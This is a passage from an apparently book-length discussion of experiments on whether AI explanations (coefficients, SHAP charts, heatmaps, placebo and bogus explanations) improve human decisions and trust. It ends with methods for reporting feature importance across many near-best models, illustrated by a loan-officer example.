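One way to give explanations the best chance of helping is to show people exactly how a simple model works. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments that did this, with 3,800 participants on Mechanical Turk. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression that explained 82% of the variation in prices. Some saw its coefficients, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or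 eight features, but both versions gave the same rounded prediction for nearly every apartment, so differences between groups came from how the model was presented.

Coefficients contain more information than importance scores because they give the direction and size of each feature's effect. In this case they also described the model completely, so an unfaithful explanation could not have misled any participant.

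In the first experiment, 1,250 people saw 12 apartments. For each apartment, those who had a model guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model guessed its predictions most accurately. But on ordinary apartments they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model. Following it more closely would have improved their estimates, because the model was more accurate than the participants.

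The last two apartments were unusual because they had only one bedroom each but two and three bathrooms, respectively. The model did not account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to its prediction however few bedrooms there were. Participants who saw the coefficients could have worked this out, but their estimates for the apartment with three bathrooms stayed closer to the model's inflated prediction than the estimates of participants who could not see inside the model.

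The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices typical of the United States as a whole, had the same result. Judging from the test statistics, the difference between the groups was fairly small, about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues invented the apartment with three bathrooms, so it had no true price, but they reasonably assumed that the model's prediction was too high.

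Participants who saw the model's coefficients made larger errors in estimating the price of the real two-bathroom apartment than those who had the model but did not see its coefficients. People with no model did better than either group, but having a model helped on ordinary apartments.

In the third experiment, 999 participants estimated the price of every apartment before they learned there was a model, then revised their estimates. This time, seeing the coefficients made no significant difference on the unusual apartments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people who had already thought about an apartment were more likely to notice it was odd. Participants' first estimates may also have pulled their final ones away from the model's prediction.

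The fourth experiment tested whether the coefficients had distracted people from the apartments. Some of the 800 participants saw a message saying that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asking them to take this into account. Among those who didn't see the message, people shown the coefficients again stayed closer to the inflated predictions, by nearly 0.4 standard deviations. When the message appeared, both groups moved further from the model's predictions, and the difference between them was no longer significant. Participants in this experiment didn't have to guess the model's prediction first, so anchoring on their own guesses could not explain the result.

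The message helped, but it also told participants where to look. As in the experiment on faulty image classifiers, people did better when somebody had already identified a possible problem. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that decision aids in general could check for unusual cases and warn users about them. A bank's software, for example, could warn the officer about unusual applicants.

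Coefficients can still help people understand how a model behaves. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants edited texts to make a classifier less confident in its prediction, and could see how its output changed as they practised. A linear model's coefficients helped them lower its confidence, but local explanations of BERT, a neural network for processing language, did not. People who succeed at this task have learned what changes the model's output. The apartment experiments suggest that this is not enough to recognise a wrong prediction, since the people who were best at guessing the model's output were not better at correcting it.

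### A prediction with and without its explanation

In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) separated the effect of a prediction from the effect of its explanation. They divided 300 people into six groups of 50. Three groups judged whether defendants would reoffend, and three judged whether people had high incomes. For each task, one group worked alone, one saw a model's predictions, and one saw the predictions with explanations. Each participant made 50 decisions and learned after each one whether it was correct.

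The experiment used explanations called anchors, which are if-then rules rather than importance scores. An anchor lists a few facts about a case that are enough to keep the prediction the same even if other features change. The experiment is therefore only indirect evidence about importance charts, but its question is the right one to ask about them.

On the income task, the model was about 84% accurate, and participants who saw its predictions did better than those who worked alone. Adding explanations made no significant further difference. On the reoffending task, the model was about 69% accurate, and people working alone were right 63.7% of the time. Neither predictions nor explanations significantly improved participants' accuracy on that task.

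Participants followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, so they had some ability to recognise errors. Explanations did not significantly improve this ability. Only 14 of the 200 people who saw predictions were more accurate than the model, and 10 of them had seen no explanations.

On the income task, people who saw predictions with explanations were clearly more accurate than people working alone. Alufaisan and colleagues point out that they might have concluded that explanations improve decisions if they had not also tested a group that saw only predictions. Comparison with that group showed that the predictions could account for most of the gain.

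*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested the same people at three stages rather than comparing groups. They answered each question alone, then again after seeing an AI system's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose substantially, to 49.8%, after they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence increased over the three stages. The test statistics imply that there were only about 27 participants, so the study could have missed a modest benefit from the explanation.

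The participants had read that the system was about 76% accurate. If that held for these questions, they could have gained more than 25 points by always following it. They were less likely to adopt the system's conflicting answer when they had been confident in their own. Their main problem was rejecting the system's correct answers, and an explanation that only helped them spot its wrong answers would not have solved that.

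### SHAP values compared with confidence scores

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* tested SHAP values. Participants predicted whether people in US census data earned more than $50,000 a year, with help from a model. After 20 practice predictions, they made 40 more, on cases split equally among five levels of model confidence between 50% and 100%. Each time, participants answered first, saw the model's prediction, and then chose between the two answers. They were right about 65% of the time on their own, and the model was right 75% of the time.

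Some participants also saw a confidence score, worded as the number of times out of ten that the model was correct on similar people. They switched to the model's answer more often than other participants when its confidence was above 80%, but not when it was lower. A separate group saw a bar chart of SHAP values instead, and their rate of switching hardly varied with the model's confidence, much like that of people who saw neither the score nor the chart.

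The SHAP group and each comparison group had only nine people, so the chart could have helped a little without the experiment detecting it. The effect of the confidence scores was large enough to detect even with groups this small.

Rechkemmer and Yin, by contrast, found no clear effect of confidence scores on switching. In their speed-dating experiment, each participant saw either only high scores or only low scores. Participants in the income experiment saw both and could compare one prediction with another, which may be why the scores affected their decisions.

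In principle, participants could have worked out the model's confidence from the SHAP chart. If the bars in one direction nearly balanced those in the other, the model was unsure. The study suggests that people may instead have checked whether the longest bars made sense. Marital status often had the longest bar and seemed a sensible reason to predict a high income, but this was true whether or not the model was confident.

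The loan officer may have the same problem. If late payments are the main reason for most refusals, they will also be the main reason for most mistaken refusals, so a sensible reason is little help in telling a mistaken refusal from a correct one. She needs information about the applicant that the model didn't have, such as that a bank error caused the late payments.

Confidence scores did not improve participants' decisions either. When the model's confidence was low, participants were usually unsure too, and their own answers were even less accurate than the model's, so knowing when to doubt a prediction did not help them replace it with a better one.

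### Heatmaps and placebos

Explanations might work better for images, because people are good at recognising objects. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 laypeople to judge whether a neural network had labelled images correctly. One set of images came from 1,000 everyday categories, such as animals and household objects, and the other showed 120 breeds of dog. Everybody saw the network's label and confidence score, and most groups also saw one type of explanation.

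GradCAM and Extremal Perturbation highlight the parts of an image that influenced the network's prediction. Another heatmap highlighted the most prominent object without using the network. The last explanation showed three training images from the predicted category that were most similar to the image by the network's measure.

| What users saw besides the confidence score | Right on everyday images | Right on dog breeds |
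|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap made without the network | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On everyday images, the three heatmaps did not differ significantly, but similar images worked significantly better than GradCAM and the heatmap made without the network. On dog breeds, people were significantly less accurate with either Extremal Perturbation or similar images than with the confidence score alone.

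These percentages come from a deliberately difficult mix of images. A third had correct labels, a third had wrong ones, and the researchers had altered the remaining third to fool the network. Someone who judged every label to be wrong would have been right about 67% of the time, which is better than any group did on dog breeds.

Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how people would do on everyday images in their usual proportions. A rule that accepted labels above a certain confidence score, with no human involved, was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only confidence scores were right 84.8% of the time. Adding heatmaps raised this to as much as 88.8%, one of the clearer gains from explanations in these experiments.

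But the heatmap made without the network also helped. People shown any of the three types of heatmap beat the automatic rule by about six to eight points, while those shown only confidence scores beat it by four. So at least part of the benefit must have come from something other than information about the network. A heatmap may help by drawing attention to the main object. On dog breeds, every group that saw confidence scores, with or without heatmaps, did worse than the automatic rule.

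A heatmap that ignores the network can serve as a placebo. It looks like an explanation, so if it helps people as much as a real one, the content of the real one can't be responsible. Experiments that compare an explanation with a blank space can't separate the effect of its content from the effect of having something to look at. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) used a placebo explanation as the control in a large experiment on human decisions. It found that real importance scores helped only marginally, and in some cases led to worse decisions.

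### What explanations add on average

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 33 studies from 27 articles. Each study measured how often people made the right choice in a classification task and compared separate groups of people. The table gives the differences in accuracy between groups, measured in standard deviations. A positive number means that people with both predictions and explanations were more accurate than the comparison group.

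| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| With people who had no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| With people who saw predictions only | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Predictions only, studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Predictions only, studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| Predictions only, explanations that score features | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |

Most of the gain came from the predictions rather than the explanations. The first two rows draw on partly different studies, so subtracting one from the other would not give an exact share, but the difference is large. In the experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points among participants. At that scale, predictions with explanations would add nearly six points to the accuracy of people working alone, but the explanations would add only about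 one point, or four more correct decisions in 400 for the loan officer.

Even this may overstate the benefit, which was larger in studies at higher risk of bias, such as those that did not describe how they assigned people to groups or that excluded many participants. When Haag left out the studies at high risk, the average fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. Importance scores and heatmaps did slightly better than examples or counterfactuals, but the differences between types of explanation could easily be due to chance.

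Single experiments can easily miss an effect this small. A comparison of two groups of 50, like those in Alufaisan and colleagues' study, has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.56 standard deviations. To have the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.09, it would need more than 1,900 people in each group. So the many studies that found no significant benefit are compatible with Haag's estimate and don't prove that explanations add nothing.

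The average could also hide larger effects in opposite directions. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of experiments on explanations and decisions, describes a study in which people and the AI system were about equally accurate, and explanations made people's decisions worse when the system was wrong. If explanations also helped people accept correct predictions, the two effects could nearly cancel out. Haag's analysis covers total accuracy, so it can't show how often this happens. A lender that cares most about catching mistaken refusals would need to measure separately how often people catch them.

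## How far the presence of an explanation raises trust

Haag estimates that explanations add only about one percentage point to the accuracy of people's decisions. They seem to affect trust more. Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* and found a correlation of 0.20 between AI systems' explainability and people's trust in them. They call this moderate, though it means explainability accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust. In an experiment with two equal groups, a correlation of that size would correspond to a difference in trust of about 0.4 standard deviations, compared with Haag's estimate of 0.09 for accuracy.

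An average change in trust doesn't show what people were responding to. A loan officer may trust her model more because a feature-importance chart shows that it relies on late payments, which she knows are a sensible basis for a decision. But if any chart would have had the same effect, she can't judge from her trust whether this one is good.

Some results suggest that trust depends more on having an explanation than on what kind it is. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), 213 people rated a system higher on a trust questionnaire when it came with an explanation. Their ratings did not differ significantly between explanations in pictures, rules and ordinary language. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that adding text written by a language model to explanation charts raised people's ratings of their trust and understanding (Cohen's *d* of 0.39 and 0.47).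 Neither result shows whether an explanation with false or missing content would have raised ratings as much. Other researchers have tested that directly, with conflicting results.

### Explanations with no content

The idea that an empty reason can persuade people comes from a psychology experiment by Langer and colleagues in 1978. A researcher asked people at a library copier to let her go first. When she wanted to copy only five pages, 60% agreed if she gave no reason and 94% agreed if she said she was in a rush. If she gave the empty reason "because I have to make copies", 93% agreed. When she asked for a bigger favour, a real reason worked better than an empty one.

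*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) repeated the small-favour version with an app that recommended meals. Thirty people, all with a background in information technology, used it to plan a diet for an imaginary mother who disliked salad. Ten saw no explanations, and ten saw real ones, which described how the app used the mother's details and how certain it was. The other ten saw empty ones, such as a message that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm".

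| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Strongly agreed | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Chose the recommended salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The gap between two and nine is unlikely to be due to chance, so this is fair evidence that an empty explanation can raise stated trust. It is much weaker evidence that real explanations raise trust no more than empty ones. Twice as many people strongly agreed when the explanation was real. With ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an advantage.

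The empty explanations also contained some information. One told users that they would get the best result with the recommended meal "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The reason is worthless, but the group with no explanations apparently didn't see the promise of the best result. All four people who chose the salad after an empty explanation said they wanted the best result for the mother.

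### Mistakes that people can see

Meaningless explanations lowered trust in an experiment by Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), reported in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*. Participants labelled 15 tweets as offensive or inoffensive, then labelled them again with help from a classifier that was 97%, 76% or 3% accurate. The least accurate classifier was a copy of the most accurate one, trained on reversed labels. Participants saw the tweets with no highlights, with the four words that most influenced the classifier highlighted, or with four random words highlighted. The researchers confirmed that the influential words alone reproduced almost all the classifier's predictions, while random words often didn't.

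The table gives the average trust that 286 participants reported on a five-point scale. It also gives the share of opportunities in which the classifier led people to change a right answer to a wrong one, which directly measures overreliance.

| Classifier's accuracy | Stated trust: no highlights | Stated trust: faithful | Stated trust: random | Misled: no highlights | Misled: faithful | Misled: random |
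|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 6% | 36% | 17% |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 11% | 12% | 13% |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 9% | 7% | 7% |

Accuracy had the largest effect on stated trust. Every version of the 97% classifier scored higher than any version of the 76% classifier, and every version of the 76% classifier scored higher than any version of the worst one. Highlights never raised stated trust. For the 76% classifier, only random highlights lowered it, so people responded to the quality of the explanation. For the best classifier, both random and faithful highlights lowered it. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that even faithful highlights may disappoint people who expect a program to reason as they do, because the classifier relies on statistical patterns.

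Random highlights left each classifier's predictions unchanged. More generally, an explanation can misrepresent a model while the model's accuracy hardly changes.

In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), 60 students watched a simulated system label 40 pictures as cats or dogs. The system was right 95% of the time for half the students and 70% for the rest. A third saw no explanations, a third saw boxes around sensible features such as ears and snouts, and a third saw boxes around the background or plain patches of fur. The students then predicted whether the system would be right about 50 new pictures and estimated its accuracy.

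The odd boxes lowered students' trust in the system. Students who had seen them expected it to fail more often than it had, whether it was 95% or 70% accurate. Sensible boxes made no difference to trust compared with having no explanation.

The students were judging plausibility, which Nourani and colleagues distinguish from faithfulness, and there was no real model for the boxes to describe. Their low estimates were wrong for this system but reasonable, because a model that recognised dogs by the grass behind them, as Ribeiro and colleagues' model recognised wolves by the snow, might fail on a dog indoors.

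### Mistakes that people can't see

In *Explaining the Unexplainable* (Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues, 2024), 162 people worked on problems much harder than recognising an offensive tweet or a cat, such as whether a patient had a high risk of stroke, whether it would rain the next day, or whether water was safe to drink. Participants gave an answer, saw the prediction of a system called SAL3, and could then change their answer. SAL3 guessed at random, and the researchers had chosen cases on which it was right exactly half the time.

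Half of the explanations people saw cited similar cases. One reported that about 86% of people with similar values also had a low risk of stroke. The others listed features that would supposedly have reversed the prediction if they had been different. The statistics were real, but SAL3 hadn't used them. (A reader would also need the base rate to know whether 86% was unusual.)

Among people who had first disagreed with SAL3, those who saw these explanations had 2.18 times the odds of switching to its answer (95% interval 1.04 to 4.56). People who saw the explanations also felt more confident in their final answers, and their odds of giving a higher trust rating were 2.68 times as high on one question and 1.98 times as high on another. The experiment shows that misleading explanations can raise trust, but it had no group with genuine explanations, so it can't show whether misleading ones raise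 trust as much.

Sadeghi and colleagues argue that much of the conflict between studies comes from differences in how hard the system's answers are to judge. If users can easily see whether an answer is right, they judge the system by its performance and have little use for the explanation, except perhaps to notice faults. If they can't, they look for other signs of competence, such as an explanation. This fits the results for tweets, pets and stroke risk, and also for the diet app, because nobody could check whether the meals would lead to weight loss.

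The experiments also differ in how plausible their explanations were. As an explanation, four random words from a tweet look wrong at a glance, whereas a statistic about similar patients sounds like a good reason. The implausible explanations came with easy tasks and the plausible ones with hard tasks, so either difference could explain why trust fell in one case and rose in the other. To separate the two, researchers would need to test plausible but false explanations on easy tasks and obvious nonsense on hard ones.

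The evidence within the hard tasks is also mixed. If uncertainty makes people depend on explanations, explanations should have mattered most to those who were least sure of their first answers. In Sadeghi and colleagues' experiment, explanations raised the chance of adopting SAL3's answer from about 71% to 87% among the least confident participants and from about 10% to 14% among the most confident. The effect was larger for the least confident in percentage points, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant when the researchers compared odds.

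*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) reports a contrary result. People who could see all the relevant features relied on an AI system more when it gave them a counterfactual that stated a range of values rather than a single value. When the researchers hid key features, which should have made the task harder, the effect disappeared, and everybody followed the system most of the time, with or without an explanation. Sadeghi and colleagues allow for something like this, suggesting that very uncertain users may give up on understanding the system and ignore its explanations. This may be true, but it makes their account hard to refute, because a hard task could then either increase or remove the effect of an explanation.

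### The Eurovision experiment

In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) used another system that was right half the time. At first sight, their results suggest that false explanations made people less willing to follow it. Eighty people heard clips of ten old Eurovision Song Contest entries and guessed whether each had come first or last. They then saw the system's predictions and could change their answers. Half also saw what the researchers call bogus explanations, which a chatbot had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics.

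Seven of the 40 people shown bogus explanations adopted the system's answer at least once, compared with ten of the 40 shown none. A difference of three people could easily be due to chance. When the system disagreed with them, people in both groups switched to its answer 8% of the time on average. The experiment therefore found no sign that bogus explanations increased agreement, but it doesn't show that they reduced it. People shown explanations reported slightly more trust, but only 31 participants completed the trust questionnaire.

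Hardly anyone switched, whereas people in the SAL3 experiment often did. Prior knowledge is a likely reason for the difference. The participants had heard the music, and they had read that the system used only the artist, country and lyrics. In a small pilot study, people with that limited information were right 66% of the time, while people who watched the performances were right 84% of the time. Participants in the main experiment therefore had good reason to think they had relevant information that the system lacked, whereas few people have that advantage when the subject is the chemistry of drinking water.

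Participants rejected the system, but not because they recognized its explanations as unfounded. Some explanations mentioned the singer's emotional delivery, although the system had no access to the music, and no participant pointed this out. Only two of the 23 people who commented on the explanations called them implausible, although several thought the system had too little information to do well.

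### Stated trust and behaviour

Whether an explanation appears to raise trust also depends on whether researchers measure the trust users report or their reliance on the model. According to *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, researchers commonly measure how often users agree with the model, but some see agreement as evidence of how persuasive an explanation is.

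Reported trust and the tendency to follow a model's mistakes can move in opposite directions. People who used the best tweet classifier without highlights reported the most trust in it but followed its mistakes least often. Those who saw faithful highlights reported less trust but followed its mistakes six times as often. The classifier made only about one mistake in each set of 15 tweets, so with about 32 people in each group, the difference is between roughly 11 people with highlights and two without. Papenmeier and colleagues warn that this measure varied a lot and needs further testing.

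A larger experiment found a similar split, and its results are among the more encouraging for importance scores. In *AI Trust*, de Brito Duarte, Correia and colleagues (2023) had 211 people play a game in which they decided which mushrooms were safe to eat. An AI system advised them, and after each mushroom they learned whether they had chosen well. Everyone played twice, once with a 96% accurate model and once with a 60% accurate one. One group saw LIME's importance scores, another saw counterfactuals, and a third saw only the recommendations.

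| | Importance scores | Counterfactuals | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust on a questionnaire (0 to 7) | 4.98 | 4.60 | 4.50 |
| Followed the 96% model | 93% | 84% | 84% |
| Followed the 60% model | 75% | 81% | 84% |

On the questionnaire, importance scores raised trust in both the good model and the bad one. De Brito Duarte and colleagues conclude that explanations seem to lead to overreliance when a system may perform badly. But the players' behaviour suggests the opposite, since those with importance scores followed the bad model less often than the other groups did and the good model more often. Players without explanations reported less trust in the bad model than in the good one but followed both equally often.

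Following a good model more than a bad one is consistent with appropriate reliance, although the rates don't show whether players rejected the right recommendations. The researchers think players noticed the uncertainty in LIME's output. If so, the benefit may have come from something close to a confidence score rather than from the importance scores.

Counterfactual explanations did no better than no explanation on either measure, so the presence of an explanation wasn't enough to raise trust in this game. The model's accuracy raised average trust on the questionnaire by 1.3 points, more than any explanation did. Importance scores raised it by about half a point.

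When the stakes were higher, so that it took fewer poisonous mushrooms to make the player ill or end the game, people said they trusted the bad model less but followed it about as often. Higher stakes also did not significantly change the effect of explanations on stated trust. In the copier experiment, by contrast, an empty reason stopped working when the favour was large. However, losing a game is a mild consequence compared with a bad loan.

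### Trust in the model and trust in the explanation

Most of these experiments asked people whether they trusted the system. The loan officer may also need to decide separately whether she trusts the chart, because a chart can faithfully describe a bad model.

Researchers have seldom measured trust in the explanation itself, as opposed to trust in the model. *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 21 comparative user studies from 2015 to 2019, 15 of which measured trust in the model. Of the 17 that included explanations, only three measured trust in the explanation, and only two varied how faithful it was. A study that does neither can show that explanations change people's opinion of a model, but not whether people can recognise a reliable explanation. The practice may have changed since 2019, but neither the SAL3 experiment nor the mushroom game measured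 trust in the explanations separately.

### How long people look

If people barely read an explanation, its content can't have much influence on their trust. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found this problem by accident in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*. They had 283 people predict whether university students would graduate or drop out, first alone and then with a system that was right about 73% of the time. Some people saw no explanation, while the others saw the same type of importance scores as coloured highlights in the student's data, as a bar chart or as written text.

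In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation. The researchers had hidden an instruction to choose the wrong answer inside one explanation, and 87% of those who saw it did not follow it. People who decided quickly were about as accurate as those who took longer, and everyone who saw the hidden instruction had already given the answer the system recommended. Both findings counted against the researchers' first suspicion, that participants weren't taking the task seriously.

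People spent about half as long on their second decision when the system agreed with them as when it didn't, so they seem to have skipped explanations mainly when they saw nothing to explain. This saves time, but it means users will usually miss a faulty reason for a prediction they already agree with. A loan officer who expects a refusal may never look at the chart that shows the model is refusing the applicant for a bad reason.

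When the system disagreed with people who had no experience of AI, a bar chart multiplied their odds of switching to its answer by about 4.9 and a text explanation by about 6.5, while highlights made no clear difference. The intervals are very wide (1.2 to 21 for the bar chart), so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. Still, similar information was more persuasive in some formats than in others. This conflicts with the finding that format didn't affect questionnaire ratings, but the two studies measured different things and used different tasks.

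The explanatory text was persuasive whether or not the system was right. Among people without AI experience, those who read it switched to the system's answer 77% of the time when they had been wrong and the system was right, and 73% of the time when they had been right and the system was wrong. Among people with AI experience, the figures were 51% and 37%. Experienced users were misled less often, but they also rejected more good advice. These comparisons by experience are descriptive, and the researchers can't tell whether experience made people better at reading the explanations or just more sceptical.

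Other evidence is mixed on whether prior knowledge limits how much explanations raise trust. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), people made loan decisions with different versions of an AI system. Average trust rose from 2.98 out of 5 without explanations to 3.51 with basic ones and 4.22 with interactive ones, and having an explanation at all influenced novices the most. But in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), practitioners who look for brief awakenings in sleep recordings also trusted the system more with explanations. Their average trust score was 7.3 without explanations and 8.8 with them, slightly above the 8.4 they gave their own work. The study describes one participant, who had performed poorly, as a case of misplaced trust.

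### Understanding a biased model

A good explanation should lower trust if it reveals a bad model. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, found this with a model that recommended whether to approve loans and strongly favoured men. Their studies had 818 participants, few of them experts. In the first study, 438 people saw the model's decisions with one of six displays, including LIME and two types of SHAP plot. They answered questions about what the model had decided and which features had influenced it, and then rated its fairness and their trust in it.

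People who understood the model better trusted it less, with a correlation of −0.28. Perceived bias accounted for almost all of this link, and understanding had no clear effect of its own once Kaufman and colleagues controlled for how biased people thought the model was. Of the six displays, people most trusted a set of graphs showing how the prediction would change with each feature, but that display had nearly the lowest comprehension score.

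A correlation can't show that better understanding caused the lower trust, so the researchers then changed one thing at a time. Adding explicit numbers to those graphs raised comprehension by 0.68 standard deviations and perceived bias by 0.22, and lowered trust by 0.26. Another experiment kept an easily understood display but replaced the model with a fairer one, which lowered perceived bias by 0.33 standard deviations and raised trust by 0.44. In these experiments, people's trust responded to what the explanation revealed, not just to its presence.

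Every participant saw some explanation, so the experiments don't show whether people would trust a model more with an explanation they misunderstood than with none. Most people also know to look for sex discrimination, and some participants called even the fairer model discriminatory just because its features included sex and age. They may not react the same way to a less familiar fault, such as a model's reliance on which hospital a patient attended. Participants also trusted the model more when they thought it would give them a loan, so their trust partly reflected self-interest.

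In the last experiment, the researchers changed only how the biased model was displayed. One version was as simple as possible, while the other added graphs that appeared when users moved the mouse over a feature. People understood the two almost equally well, but those with the more complicated version saw less bias and trusted the model 0.20 standard deviations more. A bank could therefore raise the officer's trust by making its model fairer or by making the unfairness harder to notice, and a survey of her trust wouldn't show which it had done.

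## What to add to the display, and what each addition tells the user

A display can increase the loan officer's trust in the model without helping her judge it. To judge the model, she needs information that an accuracy figure and five feature-importance bars don't provide. Someone could supply most of this information, but the officer usually can't do so herself.

| What the officer wants to know | What would tell her | Who can produce it |
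|---|---|---|
| Do other good models rely on this feature? | A range of importance over the near-best models | Developers |
| Which rankings can she repeat safely? | The rankings that all the near-best models share | Developers |
| Could a feature missing from the data change the picture? | A wider range that allows for it | An analyst willing to make two assumptions |
| Would retraining change the chart? | An interval from repeated training | Developers |
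| Would other models explain this applicant's prediction in the same way? | A score for agreement between models | Developers who have kept several models |
| What if the applicant's income were higher? | A new prediction with a different income | The officer, if the software allows it |
| Does the chart depend on the explanation method? | Several methods side by side | Anyone who can run the model many times |
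| Whose records did the model learn from? | A description of the training data | Whoever collected the data |

### Importance over all the good models

The officer's chart describes one model. To report how much good models in general rely on a feature, Fisher and colleagues proposed model class reliance, the lowest and highest reliance on the feature among all the models in a Rashomon set:

$$\left[\min_{f \in R_\epsilon} MR(f),\ \max_{f \in R_\epsilon} MR(f)\right]$$

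Here $MR(f)$ is a model's error after shuffling the feature divided by its error before shuffling. Suppose only four loan models of a given class come within one percentage point of the best. The officer's chart describes Model A. All the figures are invented, and the middle columns give the fall in accuracy when the developers shuffle each feature.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Model class reliance |
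|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85.0% | 84.75% | 84.5% | 84.25% | |
| Late payments | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 1.39 to 1.71 |
| Debt relative to income | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 1.19 to 1.46 |
| Income | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 1.13 to 1.45 |
| Loan amount | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1.06 to 1.19 |
| Years in current job | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 to 1.07 |

Shuffling late payments raises the error of every good model by at least 39%, so the officer can say that good models of this class rely on them. None relies much on years in the current job. For income, the increase ranges from 13% to 45%, so the data don't determine how much a good model relies on it.

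Ranges for single features can mislead when one feature can replace another. In the earlier example of stated and confirmed income, the importance of either income ranges from 0 to 2 across models that put a weight between 0 and 1 on each. A reader might conclude that a good model could do without both. Under the same definition, developers can also shuffle several features together. Shuffling both incomes raises the squared error by 2 in all of these models, so the range for the pair is a single number well above zero.

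The width of a range also depends on which models the developers allow. If the weights on the two incomes can take any values that add up to 1, the importance of either income has no upper limit. The display should show each range with the tolerance and the class of models used to compute it.

Ranges can also provide evidence about a model that outsiders can't inspect. COMPAS is a commercial program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Fisher and colleagues trained models to predict its scores from public records in Broward County, Florida, and calculated how heavily a good imitation could rely on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and features that could stand in for them were probably not the dominant factors in the scores. This conclusion assumes that at least one good imitation relies on those features as much as COMPAS does, which nobody can check without access to the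 program.

The main difficulty is finding the extremes, since a few retrained models may miss them. Fisher and colleagues developed procedures for linear models and a more flexible relative, kernel regression, but left neural networks as an open problem. Researchers have since found ways to list or approximate the good models in other classes, including small decision trees. In *Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability*, Li, Barnard and Deng propose drawing a small sample of good models with varied importance scores. Sampling makes the task more manageable, but the resulting range can be too narrow.

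### Rankings that all good models share

In the table, late payments rank above income in each of the four models. The importance of late payments ranges from 0.06 to 0.11 and that of income from 0.02 to 0.07. Because these ranges overlap, a user who saw only the ranges might think income could matter more.

Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, keep this kind of information by reporting only statements that hold for every good model. The result is a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs of features unranked. All four loan models rank seven of the ten pairs the same way. Late payments rank above income and loan amount, debt ranks above loan amount, and years in the current job ranks last. The order of the other three pairs differs between models: late payments versus debt, debt versus income, and income versus loan amount.

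Averaging the four charts would hide these gaps. Debt's average importance is 0.053 and income's is 0.045, so a chart of averages would put debt first, even though income ranks higher in model C. The gaps are also less of a defect than they look, because *The Attribution Impossibility* proved that no complete ranking of strongly correlated features can be both faithful and stable.

Finding a partial order takes the same search through the Rashomon set as finding a range, and one unusual model can remove a ranking. If a fifth model with 84% accuracy gave income a score of 0.08 and late payments 0.07, the officer could no longer say which mattered more. With a generous tolerance, few rankings may remain. Those rankings may still be wrong about borrowers, since every model could have learned from the same faulty records.

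### Features that nobody recorded

A feature's importance also depends on which other features are in the data. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (Donnelly, Katta and colleagues, 2026) shows this with records of 10,459 people from FICO, the credit-scoring company. The share of a person's accounts that carried a balance seemed important for predicting repayment when it was the only feature. Once the researchers added other features, the interval for its importance included zero. A risk score that banks often buy from outside agencies stayed important in every near-best model, but the dataset left out likely predictors, such as income, that might have changed this result.

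Their method, UNIVERSE, calculates how important a feature might be if the model could also see what is missing. It treats the hidden information as dividing people into groups, each with its own best model. The analyst sets a limit on how badly any of these models would predict outcomes for the whole population. All the models within that limit form a larger Rashomon set. The feature's importance in the ideal model, which sees everything, then lies with high probability in

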